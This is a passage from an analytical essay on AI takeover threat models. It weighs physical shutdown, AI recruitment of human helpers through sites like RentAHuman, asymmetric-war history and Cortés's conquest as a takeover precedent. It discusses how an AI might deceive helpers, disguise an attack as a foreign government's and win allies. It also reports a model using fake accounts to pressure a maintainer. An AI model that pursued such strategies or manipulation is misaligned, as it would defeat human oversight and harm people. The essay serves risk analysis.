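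*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the conversations and notebooks from one of the core tasks, suggests that bad advice was a larger part of the problem than it first appeared. The task began with a planning step on a computer. The original figures implied that 56 people in the language-model group had got the planning right and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. But only 29 of the 56 had a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been more careful than the others in general, which would make the bench work look easier than it was. Still, the models had failed at planning, which required no physical skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

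This weakens the trial as evidence for a lasting human advantage, since part of the gap it found was specific to one generation of models. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. The UK AI Security Institute also states that novices in its unpublished internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers, and Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in their trial. Forecasters who had seen that trial's results expected only slow improvement, with a median prediction of 7% for the language-model group in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

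Interpreting experimental results is also difficult. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks that test whether AI agents can interpret raw data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images. An AI directing physical work remotely would have to rely on such evidence, and often on a helper's description of it.

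The novices are also an imperfect stand-in for the people an AI would use. Their results show roughly what an AI could achieve through untrained helpers with nobody to ask. If it could hire an experienced technician, it would gain tacit knowledge as well as physical help, much as Britain did when its scientists came home from Los Alamos. But the technician would also be much better able than a novice to recognize what the work was for.

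### Switching things off and working by hand

In a conflict, people can do many useful things that software can't do directly. They can turn off a building's electricity, cut its cables, carry away its computers or stop the trucks that bring its spare parts. They can make plans in a room without electronics and send them by courier. None of this takes exceptional intelligence, and a model that predicted all of it might still not be able to prevent it.

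People can also keep some services running without computers. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand, and they operated parts of the network manually for months afterward. After malicious software disabled the shipping company Maersk's computers in 2017, its chairman said that staff had still handled about 80% of the usual volume while they rebuilt the system.

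These examples are encouraging, but the attackers were people and the damage was limited. Maersk's employees had working telephones and customers whose computers mostly still worked. A society that had to switch off everything at once could not rely on other people's working systems in this way. Shutting down the networks and data centers the AI uses would kill people even if the AI did nothing, because hospitals, water companies and food distributors use them too.

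The ability to work by hand is also tacit knowledge, so people can lose it. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced bomb designers by 1995, and the number was falling fast as people retired or left. The number of engineers who know how to run a grid without its control system can shrink in the same way. As AI takes over more routine work, fewer people will practice doing it manually, and the skill may be gone when it is needed.

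The drawbacks are clearest for global measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, considers three ways governments could respond to a hostile AI that had already spread around the world: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialized AI systems to fight the hostile one. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three is reliable, and each would be very hard to carry out and could cause catastrophic collateral damage.

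Vermeer's analysis counts against the view that people could always shut an AI down, but it assumes the AI has already escaped and copied itself widely. Seizing a single data center before that happens would be much cheaper and more likely to work. The advantage of physical access depends heavily on how early people use it. Even early on, there may never be a single site to shut down, because commercial models already run in many data centers at once.

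Acting early means acting before the evidence is clear. In exercises run by RAND, participants play senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was responsible was a key need. An AI that made its attack look like the work of a foreign government might delay its opponents' response by days, or start a war between them.

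The umbrella calculation from Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument can show why this hesitation is reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a hostile AI is behind an attack, *s* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *w* the harm if nobody stops it and *c* the harm the shutdown itself does. A shutdown is worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *w* is greater than *c*. Suppose *w* is 100 and *s* is 25%. If *c* is 20, officials should order the shutdown only when they are more than 80% sure that an AI is responsible. If hospitals and water companies had practiced working without their networks, *c* might fall to 5, and officials could then act when they were just over 20% sure. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that paper records and hand-operated valves would both limit the damage and let people use their physical advantage while it still worked.

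### Hiring hands

The main reply from those who expect the AI to win is that, even without a body, it could get people to act for it. Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes essay that AIs could recruit human allies with money, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that an AI could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of new robots. He also doubts that it would need a physical presence, because people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

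Employers and criminals both run operations from a distance, so the general point is hard to dispute. AI systems have also begun to deal with people from a distance. Claude's shop relied on people to restock its shelves, and Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Neither system manipulated people very successfully, though.

Since February 2026, AI agents have also been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman, where an agent can post a task, choose a worker and pay. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July. It also points out that no legal system recognizes the AI agent as a person. A worker who was cheated, or who had unknowingly helped with a crime, might have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible.

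Sign-ups show how many people were willing to work for an AI, but they are weak evidence of how much work got done. When Landes described the site in *Rent-a-Human* (2026), it claimed more than 70,000 registered people and about 70 connected agents, but only 83 profiles were visible. A $40 job collecting a package from a post office had attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, later mentioned live deployments, including data collection for AI companies and a laundromat with an AI manager. It lists a team of three and describes these projects partly as a way to learn how agents recover when operations fail.

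By 2026 an AI could easily find people willing to run errands for it, but it was much less clear that it could organize them to do anything complicated. That difficulty may not last, since the software is new and the better models have improved quickly at other kinds of work. An AI with money could also use ordinary recruitment agencies and contractors, which have had far longer to learn how to organize such work.

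Robots would reduce the need for helpers, and laboratory automation indicates how far. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the instruments. The person making the request needed much less skill than before, but the laboratory still depended on the know-how of the people who built and configured it, prepared its chemicals, replaced its supplies, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

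A robot that can do one job in a prepared room is far from a general-purpose robot that can repair a pump in a flooded basement. The gap resembles the one between AlphaZero and a general agent. An army of robots would need a great deal of practice on real objects, as Chelsea Finn's robot arms did, or some better way of learning. It would also need factories, which people staff and supply for now.

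### What it costs to depend on helpers

When anyone acts through others, some of them will refuse, make mistakes or talk. Suppose an AI's plan requires ten errands, and each person it hires has an 80% chance of completing one properly. If it hires one person per errand, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. It can raise those odds by hiring two or three people per errand, but each extra person might report it. The table assumes that people act independently and that one report is enough to ruin the plan.

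| People hired per errand | All ten errands done | Plan succeeds if each person has a 2% chance of reporting it | Plan succeeds if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| 2 | 66% | 44% | 8% |
| 3 | 92% | 50% | 4% |

If the people it hires rarely report what they are doing, the AI can make up for unreliable helpers by hiring more of them, and its plan has an even chance of success. That chance falls to at most 8% if one person in ten reports it. These numbers are invented, and they matter less than how strongly the result depends on suspicion. People are much harder to use if they know a hostile AI is hiring and have somewhere to report odd requests.

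An AI could lower the risk by not telling its helpers what they were helping with. A courier who delivers an ordinary-looking box has nothing to report, and the Manhattan Project employed many people who didn't know they were building a bomb. But workers who don't know the purpose of a job can't tell when it has gone wrong, and are unlikely to suggest a better way of doing it. Even the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, who knew exactly what result they wanted, had trouble recognizing bad advice. Secrecy therefore works better for simple errands such as deliveries than for skilled work, where tacit knowledge matters most.

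The AI would also need to pay people, which gives humans another way to stop it. Claude Mythos 5 got around its lack of money by using a free email service, but an AI would have to pay for warehouses and trucks. Banks can freeze its accounts, and police can question whoever rented the building. An AI that earned its money through a legitimate business would be harder to stop, but it would have to run that business well for a long time without letting customers persuade it to give away its stock.

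Human leaders have the same troubles with subordinates. Fuchs's superiors on the Manhattan Project could meet him, check his background and threaten him with prison, but they still failed to stop him from spying. An AI might be better at spotting disloyal helpers from what they wrote and said, but it would have fewer ways to punish them, at least until it had force of its own. Its helpers would also be working against their own side, so anyone who found out the truth would have an unusually strong reason to talk.

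An AI that won the fighting would still need power, cooling and replacement chips, and people currently operate and repair the equipment that supplies them. Until robots could do that work, the AI would have to keep many skilled people alive and willing to cooperate. Those people could refuse, or they could work to rule like the Paris taxi drivers, doing exactly what the AI told them to and leaving out whatever it didn't know to ask for.

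## What wars between unequal sides show

Working to rule lets people with little power hurt someone who has a lot of it. Rebels and small states have also looked for ways to fight a stronger enemy indirectly, and their wars are the best evidence we have about whom open-ended conflict has helped. But an AI could be on either side of such a war, so evidence that openness helps the weaker side is good news for humans only if they are the weaker side.

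### How often the weaker side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars since 1800 between sides of very different strength, most of them from the standard Correlates of War dataset. He measured a side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. Multiplying makes the gap look larger than it is, since a side with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers just qualifies. Some gaps were far larger, such as the one between the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, which was about 50 to 1.

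The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and Arreguín-Toft thinks the way the two sides' strategies combined explains why. A *direct* strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while an *indirect* strategy aims to break its will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla war, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, such as murdering civilians or bombing them for no military purpose. If both sides take the same approach, nothing stops the stronger side from using its power. If they take opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid that power while the war drags on, until the stronger side's public or elites lose patience.

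A 2013 reading note by the French Ministry of Defence reproduces the results from his later book. The numbers of victories below are calculated from the note's percentages.

| Strategies | Wars | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 35 (23%) |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 14 (64%) |

Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7, as the theory predicts.

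This evidence for choosing a different kind of contest rests on only 22 wars, so the weaker side's true rate of winning when the two sides take opposite approaches could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Most of the weaker side's victories, 35 of 49, came in wars where both sides took the same approach. The theory also explains little of the trend that Arreguín-Toft set out to explain. The weaker side's share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the 19th century to more than half after 1950. Over the same period, the share of wars with opposite approaches rose from 6% to 22%. By the rates in the table, that change should have added only about 7 percentage points to the weaker side's share of victories. Something else, such as nationalism or the spread of modern small arms, must account for most of the rise.

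Some of Arreguín-Toft's coding also favors the theory or the weaker side. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. He counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing worked. That rule makes failure part of the definition, so such campaigns would be expected to tend to fail. He also put each war in which the strategies changed into a single category, classifying the South African War of 1899–1902 by its final phase and Vietnam by an average of several simultaneous campaigns.

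The result can also depend on when a war is judged to be over. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft (2005), the book version, contrasts the quick American victory in Afghanistan with the Soviet Union's defeat there after a decade. The Taliban retook the country in 2021. His theory can accommodate this, since the Taliban had turned to guerrilla war after losing a conventional one, but a war he had counted as a success for the stronger side became a failure.

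It is also hard to know whether the strategies caused the results, because armies don't choose strategies at random. Arreguín-Toft says that guerrillas need somewhere safe to hide and a population willing to feed and inform them. A side with friendly villages and thick forest might do well with any strategy. He acknowledges that even perfect data would establish only a correlation, and he turns to the history of Vietnam for evidence of cause. North Vietnam's leaders studied their defeats in pitched battles, concluded that American firepower would nearly always destroy their regular units, and therefore moved more of their resources into the guerrilla campaign.

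But the weaker side did not have to invent anything. Mao Zedong had published a manual on guerrilla warfare in 1937, and American officers could read it. Arreguín-Toft's article opens with a boxing match, which has fixed rules rather than an open action space. In that 1974 match, Muhammad Ali beat the harder-hitting George Foreman by leaning on the ropes and letting him tire himself out. So the study mostly shows the value of choosing a contest that the enemy is bad at. An AI or a human resistance could do that without being more inventive than its opponent.

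The stronger side can also change the contest by removing a feature of the terrain that the weaker side depends on. In the Murid War of 1830–59, fighters in the Caucasus ambushed Russian columns and disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down enough of the forest to bring up heavy artillery and shell the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

### A weaker side wins in ten minutes

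Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million American wargame that combined simulated forces with real troops and involved more than 13,500 people. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says it tested concepts for winning quickly, including a detailed database meant to help commanders understand the enemy as a system. The American side was called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the forces of a rogue general in a country resembling Iran or Iraq.

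Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept any electronic message, so Red avoided sending them, according to his 2002 report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which stayed secret until 2024. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signaled to aircraft with flashing lights. His commanders worked from broad orders and knew one another well enough to need little further instruction. On July 26 he rehearsed an attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. He believed Blue was about to attack, so he struck first with aircraft, ships and missiles together. According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the attack sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

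Red's communications fit the popular account of a low-technology victory better than its weapons do. Van Riper wrote in his own report that the small boats, fishing fleet, mini-submarines and captured freighters had "minimal effects". He reportedly attributed most of the losses to cruise missiles.

The attack wasn't strictly an unlisted move, either, because a Blue intelligence summary from July 15 had noted that Red seemed to be training to hit a major American ship with weapons from aircraft and the surface almost simultaneously. Blue's database also described how Red communicated. Like the French before 1940, staff working for the organizers had the information they needed but misjudged it, assuming that Red would switch to cell phones and satellites once Blue had destroyed its main network.

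The organizers then put most of the fleet back in the game, counting only four ships as destroyed. In Van Riper's account, this left Blue with the minimum it needed to continue. From July 29, the exercise director gave instructions directly to Red's staff. Red had to switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could strike them, and surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue couldn't muster enough force to take them all. Only Blue's ground forces were allowed to start a fight at night. The director also refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander in the simulation, the organizers supplied his location each day until a raid killed him on the planned date.

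In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) say the organizers rebuilt the fleet several times, each time removing some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own. Anderson was on the red team.

General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the reset at a press briefing in September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. Real troops were waiting to land, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. The real ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the simulation had moved their virtual counterparts there too, although the Navy would normally have kept them beyond the horizon. The organizers had also turned off the ships' simulated self-defenses because they were attacking commercial traffic. Micah Zenko,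 who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, argues in War on the Rocks that accounts based only on Van Riper's view are misleading, and that the conflicting demands on the game made its failings inevitable.

The need to keep the real troops busy was a good reason to refloat the ships, but it didn't make the later results a fair test. Kernan's point about the ships' positions is more damaging to Van Riper's victory. If the Navy would never have sailed so close to shore, Red succeeded partly because of a flaw in the simulator, much as EURISKO's fleet benefited from loopholes in the Traveller rules. Other flaws favored Blue. The scenario was set in 2007, but the first 50 of the Navy's newest interceptor missiles were not due until 2008. Blue's ships fired 67 more than would have been available even if those 50 had arrived a year early. A retired naval officer found that a software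 fault had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but rescoring the attack without any hits from those missiles saved only one ship. We can't tell how many ships would have survived if the organizers had corrected all the flaws. Anderson and Dilegge warn that a single wargame never validates a concept, and that applies to Van Riper's methods as well as to Blue's.

Optimists can still take some encouragement from Van Riper, who beat a force full of sensors by staying off the network. People who expect the AI to win can point out that he also commanded the weaker side and won by being more inventive. His use of couriers is easier for people to copy, since an AI would have to trust human helpers with its messages. But copies of the same model might have something like the mutual understanding that Van Riper's commanders got from long acquaintance, and could act together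 without many messages. Van Riper had also spent his career in the force he was fighting. An AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about its opponents too, whereas people have much less to go on when predicting an AI.

### The conquest of Mexico

Arreguín-Toft left out the few wars in which the weaker side grew nearly as strong as its opponent during the fighting. That makes his study a poor guide to an AI takeover, because an AI that started with almost nothing would have to gain strength in this way. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo offered the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s as examples of how an AI could do this.

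Kokotajlo argued that an AI in a laboratory would not need "god-like" technology to defeat the rest of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. The Spaniards had steel, horses and cannons, but their handguns took up to two minutes to reload, and their enemies killed many of them and nearly wiped them out several times. Kokotajlo calls takeover "a diplomatic process" in which a newcomer persuades people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals may join too.

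A modest advantage could be enough because its effects compound. If a force of 500 grows by 50% with each campaign, it passes 50,000 after 12 campaigns. If it shrinks by 10% each time, about 140 remain after 12. Its final size depends less on how strong the newcomers are at first than on whether they gain more from each fight than they lose.

Cortés could recruit allies because he could talk to them. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya after a shipwreck, translated between Spanish and Maya. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a Maya town had given to the Spaniards, translated between Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and soon learned Spanish. Cortés learned through them which cities resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought the Spaniards for several weeks before joining them. An AI would need no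 interpreters, and it might know every government's grievances before approaching any government.

In November 1519 the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan. By Cortés's account, they took him prisoner within about a week and governed through him for months. The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Cortés had such control so early, and Cortés had reason to exaggerate it in his letters to the king. Whatever control he had didn't last. In 1520, while Cortés was away, his men massacred nobles at a festival. The city rose against them, Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards lost hundreds of men as they fled.

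Someone who commented on Kokotajlo's talk compared such kidnappings to the uncontainable strategies Yudkowsky describes. The commenter cited Jared Diamond's argument that Francisco Pizarro's tactic in Peru in 1532, inviting an emperor to a meeting and then seizing him, was outside the local people's frame of reference. Another commenter pointed out that the Inca understood deception and that European monarchs also walked into ambushes. The Spaniards' greater experience may have been more relevant. They had already met many unfamiliar peoples in the Americas, and Pizarro knew what Cortés had done. Experience is a more ordinary advantage than devising a strategy the victim couldn't conceive of. Today, people and AI systems can both read about these conquests, but neither has experienced a war against the other.

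### Who conquered Mexico

Historians now give the Spaniards much less credit for the conquest than older accounts did. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, describes the native peoples as rivals who sought out allies against one another. Kokotajlo himself says that 98% of Cortés's army were native allies. Tlaxcalans also carried the timbers for the ships that Cortés used on the lake around Tenochtitlan. They saw themselves as using the Spaniards to win their own war. After the victory, the Spaniards ruled largely through local elites and existing systems of tribute and labor, so at first they replaced the empire's top rulers more than they built a new empire.

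Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed much of its population, including Moctezuma's successor, before the final siege. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, but most Spaniards had acquired immunity in childhood. Whether Cortés could have won without the epidemic is uncertain. He had gained and lost power in the city before it began, and he regained power only afterward. Nobody planned the epidemic, so it is not evidence of the Spaniards' skill.

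Kokotajlo also chose his examples from successful expeditions. When someone asked about failures, he guessed that in half a dozen to a dozen expeditions in the Americas, people wandered around, found little and died. He noted that this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. An argument from precedent would be stronger if it counted every expedition, including those that met organized resistance and lost.

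These corrections weaken the conquest as evidence of what a few skilled people can do by themselves. But they may make it a more worrying precedent for takeover, because the newcomers didn't need to be strong enough to win alone. A government that used an AI to defeat its rivals might find itself in Tlaxcala's position. The Tlaxcalans were treated better than other peoples after the war, but they still became subjects of a foreign king. In 1519 they could probably have destroyed Cortés's force if they had kept fighting. This suggests that rivals could protect themselves by agreeing in advance not to ally with a hostile AI. The agreement would have to hold even when one of them was losing to another and the AI offered to help.

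### Which side an AI would resemble

The weaker side has more reason to try something unusual. If it has a 5% chance of winning an ordinary war and a 20% chance of winning by some untested method, it should try the method. The stronger side should prefer the ordinary war, because the untested method would lower its chance of winning from 95% to 80%. In the route example, either side could find the next move, so openness alone favored neither. These wars suggest that openness is still worth more to the side that would lose without it.

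At the outset, the AI might well be the weaker side. It would have no army or territory, while people controlled the power stations, the police and most of the money. Wars in which a small force beat a large one by refusing to fight on the larger side's terms would then be a warning to people. If an AI already ran much of the economy, including factories and weapons that worked without human help, people would be the weaker side, and optimists could cite the same wars as encouragement.

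| What has helped weaker sides | If the AI is weaker | If people are weaker |
|---|---|---|
| A refuge | Computers that people can't find or dare not switch off | Places without networks or sensors |
| Supporters | Companies, governments and individuals who find it useful | Other people, unless they depend on the AI for food and power |
| Restraint by the enemy | Fear of harming hospitals and water supplies | Unknown, and possibly none |
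| Division among the enemy | Rival governments | AIs with different aims |
| An enemy that can afford to quit | Unlikely if people think their survival is at stake | Depends on what the AI wants |

The last row matters most for guerrilla war. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that strong states lose small wars because they have less at stake. The United States could leave Vietnam and remain a great power. Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack overstates how little strong states care at the start, but he agrees that a long war makes them more likely to give up. Humanity couldn't withdraw from a war against an AI that wanted to control the planet. A weak AI might outlast its opponents if it wanted only to survive or to be left alone, but taking over would require something closer to Cortés's conquest. A human resistance would also struggle to outlast an AI, which might have no home to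 withdraw to and no public to grow tired of the war.

Another reason not to expect too much from a human guerrilla campaign is that guerrilla war leaves homes and families within the enemy's reach, which is dangerous when the enemy doesn't care what happens to them. The Boers decided to keep fighting as guerrillas in 1900 partly because they expected the British to treat civilians decently. Instead, the British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and won the war.

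An AI could also become the stronger side without a battle if people kept giving it control of more of the economy because it was useful. People would then have given up the position from which they could have won an ordinary conflict, and optimists who rely on human improvisation would be counting on them to win as guerrillas.

In all of these wars and exercises, people fought other people. The sides differed in weapons, numbers, experience and luck, but we have no reason to think Cortés was more intelligent than Moctezuma, or Van Riper than the officers he surprised. An AI might be more inventive than any conqueror but lack the hands, horses and drive that conquerors had. We can't extrapolate to such an opponent from differences between human commanders, or from the test scores of Swedish mayors and doctors.
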